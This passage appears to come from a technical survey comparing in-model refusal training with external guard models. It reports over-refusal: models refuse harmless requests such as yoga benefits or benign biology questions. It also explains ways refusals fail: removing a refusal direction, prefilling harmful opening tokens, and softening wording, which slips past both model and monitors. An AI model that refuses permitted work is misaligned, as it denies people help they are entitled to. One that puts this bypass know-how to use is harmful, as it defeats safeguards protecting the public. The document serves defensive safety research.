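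Without an attack, Llama 3 8B's compliance with harmful test requests fell from 12.4% to 1.2%, and compliance by Mistral 7B, which had weaker refusal training, fell from 57.8% to 4.9%. Because the method responds to what the model is writing, it should depend less on how the user phrased the request. However, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) re-tested the models against one class of deliberate attack and concluded that the original evaluation had probably overestimated their resistance.

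Latent adversarial training makes refusals hold up when the activations change slightly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternated two steps. An optimiser first finds a small disturbance δ, added to the activations for the request, that makes a known harmful reply more likely. Training then adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives the safe reply despite the disturbance:

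- disturbance: choose δ, within a size limit, to minimise loss(harmful reply | θ, δ);
- training: choose θ to minimise loss(safe reply | θ, δ).

An earlier method, which searched for troublesome wordings instead of troublesome activations, needed over 700 times as many passes through the model. The new method's advantage was in resisting attacks. It made little difference on plain harmful requests, because ordinary refusal training had already reduced Llama 3 8B's score for harmful compliance to zero.

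### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Most refusals begin with the same few words. When Gu, Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests (*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, 2025), all of its refusals began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

Safety training relies heavily on these openings to prevent harmful answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) took base models that had received no safety training and made their replies to 330 harmful instructions start with a refusal phrase. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a set opening, and to 2.1% when its replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining on ordinary text had already taught the model that people who start by declining seldom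 go on to help, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making such openings more likely.

Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between safety-trained and base models at each position of a harmful answer, and found that it was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards. When several tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the safety-trained models produced harmful content more than half the time. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

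Training rarely teaches a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example conversations don't normally include replies that do this. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own replies, and once these reliably open with a refusal, the model is almost never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. Gu and colleagues add that the KL penalty in RLHF discourages large changes, which favours a small adjustment at the position that most influences the rest of the reply.

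A model can start its reply with a refusal phrase and still answer the prompt. When *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) forced Llama 3.1 8B to start its replies this way, refusals of one set of harmless prompts rose from 10% to 29%, so the model still answered most of them.

The early evidence that safety training is shallow comes from small models released in 2023 and 2024, but later papers report the same problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that refusal weakens as a harmful reply progresses, even though the model's activations, read at suitable points, separate harmful from harmless replies more and more clearly. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the safety training of current models as shallow. It has the model write an assessment of the request and an explicit decision before the reply. The effect of training then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead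 of being concentrated in a stock phrase. Qi and colleagues had earlier added training examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, which also made the models more robust.

### Refusal as a direction in the activations

The internal signal behind a refusal is also simple. At each layer, the activations for one token form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took these points just before the reply begins and averaged them separately for harmful and harmless instructions. They called the arrow between the two averages the refusal direction.

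In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, adding a particular vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the vector from the activations made the models stop refusing harmful requests and left their other abilities mostly intact.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 groups of prompts, including hate speech, questions that lacked necessary information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, but pushing the activations along any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful and harmless prompts, and only the style of the refusals depended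 on the direction. For someone with access to the activations, the strength of the push works much like a guard model's threshold, because a stronger push makes the model refuse more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones.

The single-direction account fits reasoning models less well. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction from these models was less reliable and typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

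These findings help explain why refusal takes little extra computation. The model has to process the request anyway, and the signal that leads to a refusal arises during that processing. A model that replies without deliberating needs no extra tokens to refuse, and there is no second model to run. The findings also help explain why refusals are sensitive to wording. If one narrow signal largely determines the opening of a reply, and the opening steers the rest, then a small change of phrasing can change the response to a borderline request from a full answer to a flat refusal. XSTest's question about killing a Python process exploits the same weakness, since it is harmless but worded like a harmful request.

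### What the developer pays instead

Most of the cost is in training. Adding a rule to the protected model generally requires new training data, another round of training and new tests, unlike adding a category to Llama Guard. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Context Injection* that this is expensive to repeat. Newer methods make it easier to prepare the training data, since Constitutional AI needs revised principles instead of newly collected human labels, and deliberative alignment generates its examples automatically from the revised policy, but the model still has to be retrained.

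These defences usually have little effect on a model's general ability. In the RLHF experiments of 2022, small models lost ability on many tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. Circuit breakers lowered scores by less than 1%. Latent adversarial training lowered Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

Safety defences inside a model can also make it refuse more harmless prompts. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate on harmless WildChat prompts from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral 7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama 3 8B.

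Unlike other in-model defences, deliberation adds computation to each request. If a model writes 150 tokens about the policy before a 300-token reply, it generates 50% more tokens, and the user waits longer for the reply to begin. The increase is smaller for a model that would have reasoned about the request anyway.

### Does a refusal use everything the model understands?

The best argument for in-model defences is that the model judging the request is also able to answer it. It has the whole conversation, in every language it can handle, and is often far larger than any guard an operator would pay to run. In OpenAI's published example, o1 received a disguised request, worked out what it meant, identified the rule that applied and declined. A weaker classifier might not have understood the request. In-model defences can also improve as the model does, and they can shape the answer, whereas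 a guard can only block it.

A model can make moral distinctions that it doesn't use when refusing. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the activations between matched pairs of requests in OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The model's moral judgements drew on a broad set of features formed during pretraining, but its refusals depended on little more than a single signal of harm. Removing the refusal direction barely affected its ability to tell right from wrong. The causal test covers only one model and 42 pairs of requests. A smaller check suggested that Llama 3.1 8B draws on broader moral content when it refuses, so the difference between judgement and refusal may depend on how a model was trained.

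Research summarised in *Minionese* (2026) suggests that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and that the representation of harmfulness can persist when an attack has suppressed refusal. Xu and colleagues describe a similar gap in reasoning models, which can seem cautious in the chain of thought and still give an unsafe answer. Activation probes are meant to use the information inside the model that its refusal behaviour doesn't reflect.

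One argument against relying on the model alone is that when a refusal fails, the same model writes the harmful answer and nothing else in the system can stop it. Later fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, even when its purpose is harmless. Training offers no guarantee for any particular request either. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, call its assurances statistical because the training examples cover only a sparse sample of the conversations people might have. They note that external classifiers also learn from finite data and fixed categories, so a guard is no more certain to catch a given request.

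## How do refusal and false-positive rates compare on the same requests?

Researchers often test guard models and a model's own refusals on different prompts, which makes the two hard to compare. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM, February 2025) compared 15 defences on the same prompts, including Granite Guardian 3.0, Llama Guard 2 and the refusals of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model derived from Llama 2.

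The test used 2,220 harmful prompts and 19,870 harmless ones, split into two batches. One batch had 1,844 harmful and 9,543 harmless prompts, and the other had 376 harmful and 10,327 harmless. Some of the harmful prompts openly ask for dangerous or abusive content. Others disguise such a request, or try to make a model reveal a password or its hidden instructions. Most of the harmless prompts are ordinary questions, instructions and chat messages, but they also include the alarming-sounding ones from XSTest.

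### Working out the false-positive rates

Zizzo and colleagues report each defence's recall and precision on the two batches together. With the prompt counts, these are enough to work out the false-positive rate. Granite Guardian had a recall of 0.921 and a precision of 0.741, so:

1. It flagged 0.921 × 2,220 = 2,045 harmful prompts.
2. Those made up 74.1% of its flags, so it raised 2,045 / 0.741 = 2,760 flags in all.
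3. The other 715 flags fell on harmless prompts, which gives a false-positive rate of 715 / 19,870, or 3.6%.

The same steps give the other two rates:

| Defence | Recall | Precision | False flags | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 92.1% | 74.1% | 715 | 3.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 69.3% | 83.6% | 302 | 1.5% |
| Vicuna-13B's refusals | 60.7% | 49.6% | 1,369 | 6.9% |

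Both guards flagged more of the harmful prompts than Vicuna refused, and fewer of the harmless ones. Since they did better on both measures, there is no need to match false-positive rates before comparing recall. The gaps are also too large to be due to chance, because with 2,220 harmful prompts the margin of error on recall is only about two percentage points.

Vicuna is a weak baseline, however, because it had little training in refusing, unlike the models that companies now sell. The researchers also counted its refusals crudely, by searching each reply for 13 stock phrases. These included "Sorry", "As an" and "Hello!", so a friendly greeting or the words "As an example" could count as a refusal. Such matches probably inflate the 6.9%. Phrase matching could raise or lower the measured recall, since a model can apologise and then comply, or decline in words that aren't on the list. The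 method is still used, for example in the sample results that Cui and colleagues distribute with the OR-Bench leaderboard.

The benchmark was also unfair to Vicuna because an optimiser had adjusted a small group of the harmful prompts until Vicuna stopped refusing them. But the test contained at most 104 of these, so even if Vicuna had refused them all, its recall would have risen only to about 65%.

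The results therefore show that a purpose-built guard can be far more accurate than the refusals of a model with little safety training. They don't show how a guard compares with a model that has had deliberative alignment or safe-completion training. The gap between the two guards may partly reflect what each was designed to detect. IBM trained Granite Guardian to detect attempts at manipulation, which are common in this test, whereas Llama Guard's categories describe harmful content.

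### How much the choice of prompts matters

The table splits the results by batch to show how much the rates depend on the text. It also adds DeBERTa, a small classifier that Zizzo and colleagues trained on examples from the datasets used in the first batch, but not from those used in the second.

| Defence | Recall, first batch | False-positive rate, first batch | Recall, second batch | False-positive rate, second batch |
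|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 0.4% | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 1.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 0.8% | 49.7% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-13B's refusals | 63.7% | 4.8% | 45.7% | 8.8% |

Every false-positive rate is higher on the second batch. Unfamiliar text could explain this for DeBERTa, but the researchers trained none of the other three, so the harmless prompts must differ between the batches. Some prompts labelled harmless may not be. The researchers used messages that members of the public sent to pairs of anonymous chatbots as a source of benign prompts for the second batch. As with raw WildChat text, a flag on such a message could be correct.

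DeBERTa did surprisingly well for a model that uses 0.37 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 16 for either guard. On the second batch, it came within four points of Granite Guardian's recall with a little over half the false positives. Zizzo and colleagues offer two explanations. Public datasets may cover enough kinds of attack for a small classifier to learn them, or they may be too narrow to show a large guard's advantage on new attacks. Their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

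For the three defences in the first table, the batch results add up to the combined ones. But OpenAI's moderation service has a recall of 17% on one batch and 7% on the other, and 85% in the combined table, so the 85% must be an error.

Another of the 15 defences used Vicuna as a judge instead of relying on it to refuse. Vicuna was given a company policy and asked whether each message complied. Recall rose from 61% to 79%, but precision fell to 15%, which implies a false-positive rate of 50%. This is partly because the policy forbids messages that contain code, so a harmless programming question counts as a violation. Even so, using the same weights as a judge gave very different results from relying on the model's refusals.

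### How many false alarms for each catch

About one prompt in ten in IBM's benchmark is harmful. On those terms, Granite Guardian raised roughly one false alarm for every three correct flags. In live traffic, where harmful requests are usually much rarer, the ratio is far worse:

false alarms per catch = (false-positive rate × harmless requests) / (recall × harmful requests)

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Granite Guardian would flag about 36 of the 999 harmless requests (0.036 × 999) and catch the harmful one 92% of the time, or about 39 false alarms for each harmful request caught. The ratio would be about 22 for Llama Guard 2 and 113 for Vicuna's refusals. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, Granite Guardian's ratio would be about 390.

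By the same arithmetic, an operator who replaced Llama Guard 2 with Granite Guardian would catch 0.228 more harmful requests per 1,000 and flag almost 21 more harmless ones, or about 91 extra false alarms for each extra catch. In the benchmark's mix of prompts, there is less than one extra false alarm for each extra catch. Neither guard is better in general, since a service for schoolchildren might accept the extra false alarms and a coding assistant might not.

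At this rate of harmful requests, a guard with Granite Guardian's recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, a fortieth of the rate measured here, to raise only one false alarm for each harmful request it catches. This calculation assumes that real harmless traffic triggers the guard as often as the benchmark's harmless prompts did. It also counts all false alarms equally. Turning away 36 of every 1,000 customers would ruin most products, but sending 36 requests to a slower, more careful check might cause very little trouble.

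### What happens when a guard joins a model that already refuses

An operator who adds a guard to such a model needs to know how many harmless requests the pair will turn away. If the guard flags a share *a* of them, the model declines a share *b*, and a share *o* would trigger both, then:

false-positive rate of the stack = a + b − o

The overlap *o* can't be negative or exceed the smaller of the two rates, so the combined rate lies between the larger rate and their sum. For Granite Guardian and Vicuna on IBM's prompts, that range is 6.9% to 10.5%. If their errors were unrelated, the combined rate would be 1 − (0.964 × 0.931), or about 10.2%. Errors on harmless text probably overlap somewhat, because alarming words can mislead both a guard and a model.

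A guard can therefore raise the system's false-refusal rate by no more than its own false-positive rate. When the model over-refuses a lot, as Vicuna seems to, the guard can add almost nothing, because the model may already refuse the harmless requests that the guard flags. But if a well-trained model declined only 0.2% of ordinary harmless requests, putting Granite Guardian in front of it would raise the system's rate to between 3.6% and 3.8%, and the guard would cause nearly all of the false refusals.

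The same rule applies to recall. Granite Guardian and Vicuna together would stop between 92.1% and 100% of the harmful prompts. The guard missed 175 prompts, and the exact figure depends on how many of those Vicuna would have refused.

Some published tests measure only how often a model gives hazardous answers, including *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It grades two Mistral models from late 2024, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, as "Fair" on their own and "Good" with output moderation. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 3.5 Mini, a small Microsoft model, received a "Good" without any listed moderation. The benchmark tests only the hazards in its own standard, so a grade doesn't reflect any harmless answers that the moderation blocked.

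### Guards and refusals in coding agents

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that chat models refused less after being fine-tuned as agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The training used ordinary examples of coding or web browsing. Llama 3.1 8B refused 15.2% of a set of risky coding tasks before the training and 2.6% afterwards. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%.

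Their remedy, called PING, uses the importance of a reply's first few words by writing an opening for the agent to continue from. The simplest opening, "I can't", made a Llama web agent refuse every harmful task, but it also cut the agent's success on ordinary web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. PING searches for a less drastic opening. A language model proposes 100 openings over 20 rounds, building on the best earlier ones. PING tests each on a few harmless and harmful tasks and keeps the one with the highest total of harmless tasks completed and harmful tasks refused. Gemini's interface doesn't let others write the start of its reply, so the researchers added the text to the end of the user's request instead.

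Hahm and colleagues compared PING with two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on the coding agents:

| Defence | Harmful tasks refused, Llama | Harmful tasks refused, Gemini | Ordinary tasks completed, Llama | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 3.2% | 71.8% | 83.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.2% | 11.8% | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| WildGuard | 12.2% | 26.9% | 71.8% | 83.9% |
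| PING | 35.6% | 69.5% | 68.6% | 79.0% |
| PING and Llama Guard 3 | 38.8% | 71.8% | 68.6% | 76.6% |
| PING and WildGuard | 39.1% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 79.0% |

PING produced two to six times as many refusals of harmful tasks as either guard. Llama Guard 3 produced very few, although abuse of code interpreters is one of its 14 categories. An instruction to delete a system file may not look much like the conversations guards are trained on.

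The comparison favoured PING in one way, because the researchers selected its openings using a sample of tasks from the same benchmarks but did not adjust the guards. A guard adjusted on the same sample might have done better. PING also interfered more with ordinary tasks. Without any defence, the Llama agent completed 89 of 124 ordinary tasks. It completed four fewer with PING, one fewer with Llama Guard 3 and the same number with WildGuard.

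These results fit the stacking rule. The Gemini agent completed six fewer ordinary tasks with Llama Guard 3 alone, and six fewer with PING alone. With both, it completed nine fewer, which is more than either loss but less than their sum of 12. Completed tasks are only a rough substitute for a false-positive rate, since an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to refusal. WildGuard gave the best trade-off here. Adding it to PING raised Gemini's refusal rate on harmful tasks by 11 points with no further loss of ordinary tasks.

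Even with the best combination, the Llama agent did not refuse about 61% of the harmful tasks. It may not have completed all of these, because it sometimes tries a task and fails. For example, before PING, it refused 2.6% of the risky tasks but completed only 66%.

### Where the guard sits in a search agent

A guard can also do poorly because it checks the wrong thing. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method for search agents, which look up information in several steps before they answer. Search can make a model less safe because an agent may split a harmful request into innocent-looking sub-questions and then combine the results. The paper compares its method with two external filters, both run by gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose OpenAI model. One blocks unsafe search queries, and the other removes unsafe documents from the search results.

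The training has three stages:

1. A search algorithm explores many sequences of steps that an agent might take in response to a harmful request. Another language model estimates how likely each step is to lead to a harmful answer.
2. In each sequence that ends badly, software finds the earliest risky step, along with later ones. The original model then identifies the danger and writes a safer step to replace each risky one.
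3. Training makes the safer step more likely and the risky step less likely. Ordinary questions in the training data help the agent keep its ability to search.

These are the average shares of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer, over three sets of requests:

| System | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 45.9% | 19.1% | 32.5% |
| Search agent | 52.1% | 27.3% | 39.7% |
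| Search agent with query filter | 43.5% | 20.5% | 32.0% |
| Search agent with document filter | 45.4% | 22.2% | 33.8% |
| Search agent trained with COMPASS | 18.0% | 14.6% | 16.3% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that external guardrails provide only partial protection, but their results for the model without search suggest a narrower conclusion. Each filter brought the harmful rate back to roughly its level before the model could search. That is about as much as one could expect, because neither filter examines the user's request or the final answer, and a model that gives harmful answers from memory will continue to do so. An ordinary input or output check would have covered those cases, but the experiment didn't include one. The results are good evidence against guarding only the search tool, but little evidence about guard models in their usual role of checking requests or answers.

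COMPASS had a larger effect because it changed the agent's behaviour at every stage, including how it answered. Its advantage held with both judges, though the exact rates differed. GPT-4o mini rated 18.0% of the trained Qwen agent's answers harmful, compared with 52.1% of the untrained agent's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 27.8% of the trained agent's answers harmful, compared with 61.4% of the untrained agent's.

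Neither approach did much damage to ordinary use, as far as the tests can show. The filters changed the agents' exact-match accuracy on general-knowledge questions by less than 1.5 percentage points. COMPASS raised it by between four and seven points, as expected given that its training data included 8,000 such questions. But these questions rarely look dangerous, and the experiment included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it can't measure how often the trained agent refuses something it should answer.

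On one set of requests, the filters increased the running time by up to 11.6 times. A 120-billion-parameter filter had to check a 7-billion-parameter agent's work repeatedly, as the agent could take up to six steps. A small guard that read each request once would add much less time. COMPASS does not need a second model, and its trained agent also searched less, averaging 2.6 steps on the same requests, compared with 5.0 for the untrained agent.

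### Refusals by current models

Vicuna dates from 2023, and the agents in these experiments are small or old by 2026 standards. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a Safety Index covering 56 models. It measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on the same subjects.

The index combines five tests, one of which Artificial Analysis developed to check whether models still refuse under common kinds of attack. For now it concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns, in areas such as child safety, self-harm, offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but an operator mainly worried about harassment or legal advice will learn little from them.

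Each score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Models that behave very differently can therefore get the same score. If refusals had a weight of two-thirds, for example, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3, as would a model that refused 90% and answered 88%. The first has a false-positive rate of 30% and the second 12%, so an operator needs to look at the two rates separately.

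The index also tests proprietary and open-weight models under different conditions. Artificial Analysis reached proprietary models through their developers' online services, where a separate classifier may block a request before the model responds. It ran open-weight models on its own machines without any safety classifiers, because it wanted to reproduce what a determined user would face, and such a user can download an open model and leave the guard out. The launch article distinguishes refusals by the service from refusals by the model. Without that distinction, a proprietary model could appear to have better refusal training when a guard had blocked the requests. An open model's score describes the model alone, and a business that runs it behind Llama Guard or Granite Guardian would get a different result.

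One component of the index comes from *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a test of risks to national security and public safety. Experts wrote its 500 prompts to get past a model's safeguards, and each prompt has its own list of yes-or-no questions for marking the reply. Every prompt also has a harmless counterpart, so the two kinds of error can be compared directly. The results for older models show a steep trade-off. According to the benchmark directory on Steel.dev, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of only 14 out of 100 but declined 21.8% of the harmless prompts, the most of any of the 26 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 1.4% of them and had a risk score of 66.

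Tests on biology show that a model can refuse dangerous requests without refusing many safe ones, despite what those two results might suggest. In appliedscientific's *RefusalBench*, which uses prompts about biological research, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 3% for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 91% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. All nine refused nearly the same share of dangerous prompts, so they differ almost entirely in how well they tell the two kinds of request apart.

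RefusalBench ranks models by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. A perfect defence scores 1, and one that refuses at random scores 0. The published rates imply a score of at least 0.92 for Grok 4.20 and at most 0.09 for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 has a high refusal rate, but it refuses benign requests almost as often as harmful ones, so a biologist would find it close to useless for this kind of work. On IBM's prompts, Granite Guardian scores 0.89, Llama Guard 2 scores 0.68 and Vicuna's own refusals score 0.54.

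Youden's J weights a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false positives equally, whatever the share of harmful requests. That suits a comparison of how well defences separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but it can mislead someone choosing a defence for a live service. Granite Guardian scores well above Llama Guard 2 on J, yet if one request in 1,000 were harmful, switching from Llama Guard 2 to Granite Guardian would add 91 false alarms for each extra harmful request caught.

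The 3% and 91% apply to benign questions on a sensitive subject, not to everyday traffic, but they are more relevant to a laboratory that wants to use such a model. A guard can't undo the refusals of a model like Kimi K2.6, so the laboratory would have to retrain the model or choose another.

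## What does a guard model catch that the protected model would have answered?

Flagging a harmful request makes a system safer only if the protected model would have answered it. If the model would have refused, the user gets a refusal either way. Recall on a set of harmful requests counts flagged requests of both kinds equally, so it can overstate how much safety a guard adds.

Zhang and colleagues sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model that handles text and images, and it gave three harmful answers. Placed in front of the model, Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of the requests but prevented only one of the harmful answers. WildGuard blocked all 100 requests and prevented all three. Counting blocked requests therefore overstates how many harmful answers the guards prevented, because the model gave no harmful answer to most of those requests even without a guard.

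A guard model's blocks matter more when the protected model is less likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues also disguised harmful requests in ways that led two other models to answer 39 to 60 of every 100. WildGuard blocked only 28 to 30 of every 100, but the number of harmful answers fell by 9 to 20. Roughly a third to two-thirds of its blocks therefore stopped requests that the model would have answered.

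Overall recall is a weighted average:

overall recall = (share answered × recall on answered requests) + (share refused × recall on refused requests)

If the protected model refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a test set, a guard that catches exactly those requests will have a recall of 95% but prevent no additional harm. Recall on the requests that the model answers is a more useful measure.

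### Measuring recall on what the model answers

Karne measured this in September 2026, using 647 harmful requests from three public test sets. Each request had three versions that asked for the same thing, one original and two written by a language model. The blunt version stated the harmful aim outright, the direct version stated it plainly, and the indirect version only implied it. Two models, including the one that wrote the new versions, checked that the intent had not changed. Two people then reviewed 100 of the sets, and one found that the intent matched in 97% of them and the other in 100%. They often disagreed with the models about whether the direct or the blunt version was blunter, so comparing indirect wording with the other two is more reliable than comparing direct with blunt.

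The main protected model was Google's Gemma 4 31B. Karne sampled eight replies to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when judged against the original request, so Gemma was rarely just answering a milder question.

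Karne tested seven monitors, of which four were guard models and three were classifiers that use the protected model's activations. Two of the classifiers were probes, one using only the last token of the request and the other weighing all the tokens. The third, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Each monitor's threshold gave it a 1% false-positive rate on benign WildChat prompts.

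These are the results for indirect requests. The last column covers the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when the wording was softer.

| Monitor | Share of all 647 flagged | Recall on the 307 refused | Recall on the 340 answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
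| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Probe, last token | 43% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Probe, all tokens | 45% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Llama Guard 3 flagged 95 of the indirect requests, or 15%. Gemma refused 81 of those anyway, so the guard would have stopped only 14 of the 340 requests that Gemma answered. If it had flagged 15% of those 340, it would have stopped about 51. With this guard in place, Gemma would still have answered the other 326.

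Ranking monitors by overall recall can also put them in the wrong order. The probe that weighs all the tokens flagged more of the indirect requests than Qwen3Guard, but fewer of those that Gemma answered. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of blunt requests and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 76%, so an ordinary benchmark of blunt requests would favour Llama Guard 3. But Gemma answered only 12 blunt requests, and only six of these were among the about 608 that Llama Guard 3 flagged.

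Karne split the requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four guards' combined recall was 1.1 to 1.9 times as high on requests Gemma refused as on requests it answered. Differences between categories therefore can't explain the gap. Within a category, though, Gemma may still have answered the less serious requests, which a guard could reasonably let pass.

The 1% threshold doesn't explain the gap either. Karne also let each monitor flag 10% of harmless prompts, though few services could tolerate that many false alarms. All seven still had higher recall on refused requests, and WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 while Llama Guard 3 missed 272. The gap widened for every monitor in a stricter test, which set the thresholds on conversations from another public chatbot. In that test, Qwen3Guard missed 330 of the 344 instead of 245.

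The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are less certain than the rest. Nearly all its scores for flagged text are so close to 1 that numerical noise determined some verdicts at this threshold. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne took a majority vote over three runs.

### Why the guard and the model miss the same requests

According to Karne, both the protected model and the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so softer wording makes the model more likely to answer and the monitors less likely to flag.

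The activations fit this account. Karne computed a harm direction in Gemma, much as Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction, and measured how far each request lay along it, in standard deviations of the harmless prompts. For the 344 requests, this harm reading was 3.8 standard deviations lower in the version Gemma answered than in the blunt version it refused. Among indirect requests, the reading averaged 1.2 for those Gemma answered and 3.1 for those it refused. Latent Guard applies a threshold of 2.1 to this same reading, so it misses most of what Gemma answers. Qwen3Guard has separate weights, but its internal harm reading also falls as the wording softens.

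A steering experiment provides causal evidence. For half of the requests, Karne took Qwen3Guard's activations for the blunt version and subtracted those for the indirect version. The average difference gave an explicitness direction. Karne then added it to the guard's activations for indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered. The text itself stayed the same. These are the shares that Qwen3Guard flagged, where a push of 1 equals the average distance between the indirect and blunt versions:

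| Size of push | Explicitness direction | With the harm direction removed | Direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The column for harmless requests is the most informative. Karne computed its direction from blunt and indirect versions of 450 harmless WildChat prompts, yet it had nearly the same effect as the original direction. Bluntness alone can therefore change the guard's verdict. The experiment covers one guard and one way of finding directions, and removing one direction may leave information about harm elsewhere in the activations. Karne says the result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

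Bluntness may be a useful cue for a guard that works alone, since people who state a harmful aim outright probably mean harm more often than those who don't. But it is a poor cue for a guard that backs up a protected model, because the model already responds to it.

### Retraining a guard to ignore wording

If the guard relies too much on wording, training might correct it. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, of which Gemma answered 105 in their indirect form. The versions of the guard differed in their training data:

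- The first saw the harmful requests in their original wording, plus ordinary harmless prompts.
- The second saw all three wordings of each harmful request, plus the same harmless prompts.
- The third saw three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests.
- The fourth also saw three wordings of harmless requests that contain alarming words, and paid a penalty for moving its verdicts on harmless text away from those of the untrained guard.

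After training, Karne reset each threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The last column gives average recall on 24 other sets of harmful requests.

| Version | Recall on answered indirect requests | False positives, harmless indirect requests | False positives, XSTest | Recall on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
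| Three wordings, harmful only | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Three wordings, harmful and harmless | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus alarming words and penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

When all the indirect training examples were harmful, the guard learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm and flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of these false positives and kept recall at 89%. A looser threshold could not have achieved this, because even when the original guard flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, it caught only 68% of the requests the protected model had answered.

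The remaining problem is false positives on harmless text that contains alarming words. The original guard flagged about one of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, while the version with 89% recall flagged about 24. The extra training in the fourth version halved that number, but recall on requests that use persuasion fell by 13 percentage points. Karne got similar results with Llama Guard 3, but with more false positives. The guard's recall on indirect requests that the protected model answered rose from 5% to 91%, while its false-positive rate on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 30%, or to 13% with the fourth version's recipe.

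To reduce these false alarms, Karne added 1,350 OR-Bench prompts, which look harmful but are safe, to the training data, but the guard then missed more harmful requests. In the original-wording version, recall on the answered requests fell from 42% to 4%. In the version with 89% recall, that figure stayed roughly the same, but recall on the other sets fell from 55% to 44%, which cancelled the whole gain from training. Karne suggests that the guard learned to treat indirect writing about dangerous subjects as safe, because OR-Bench prompts are written that way, as are many real attempts to get harmful help.

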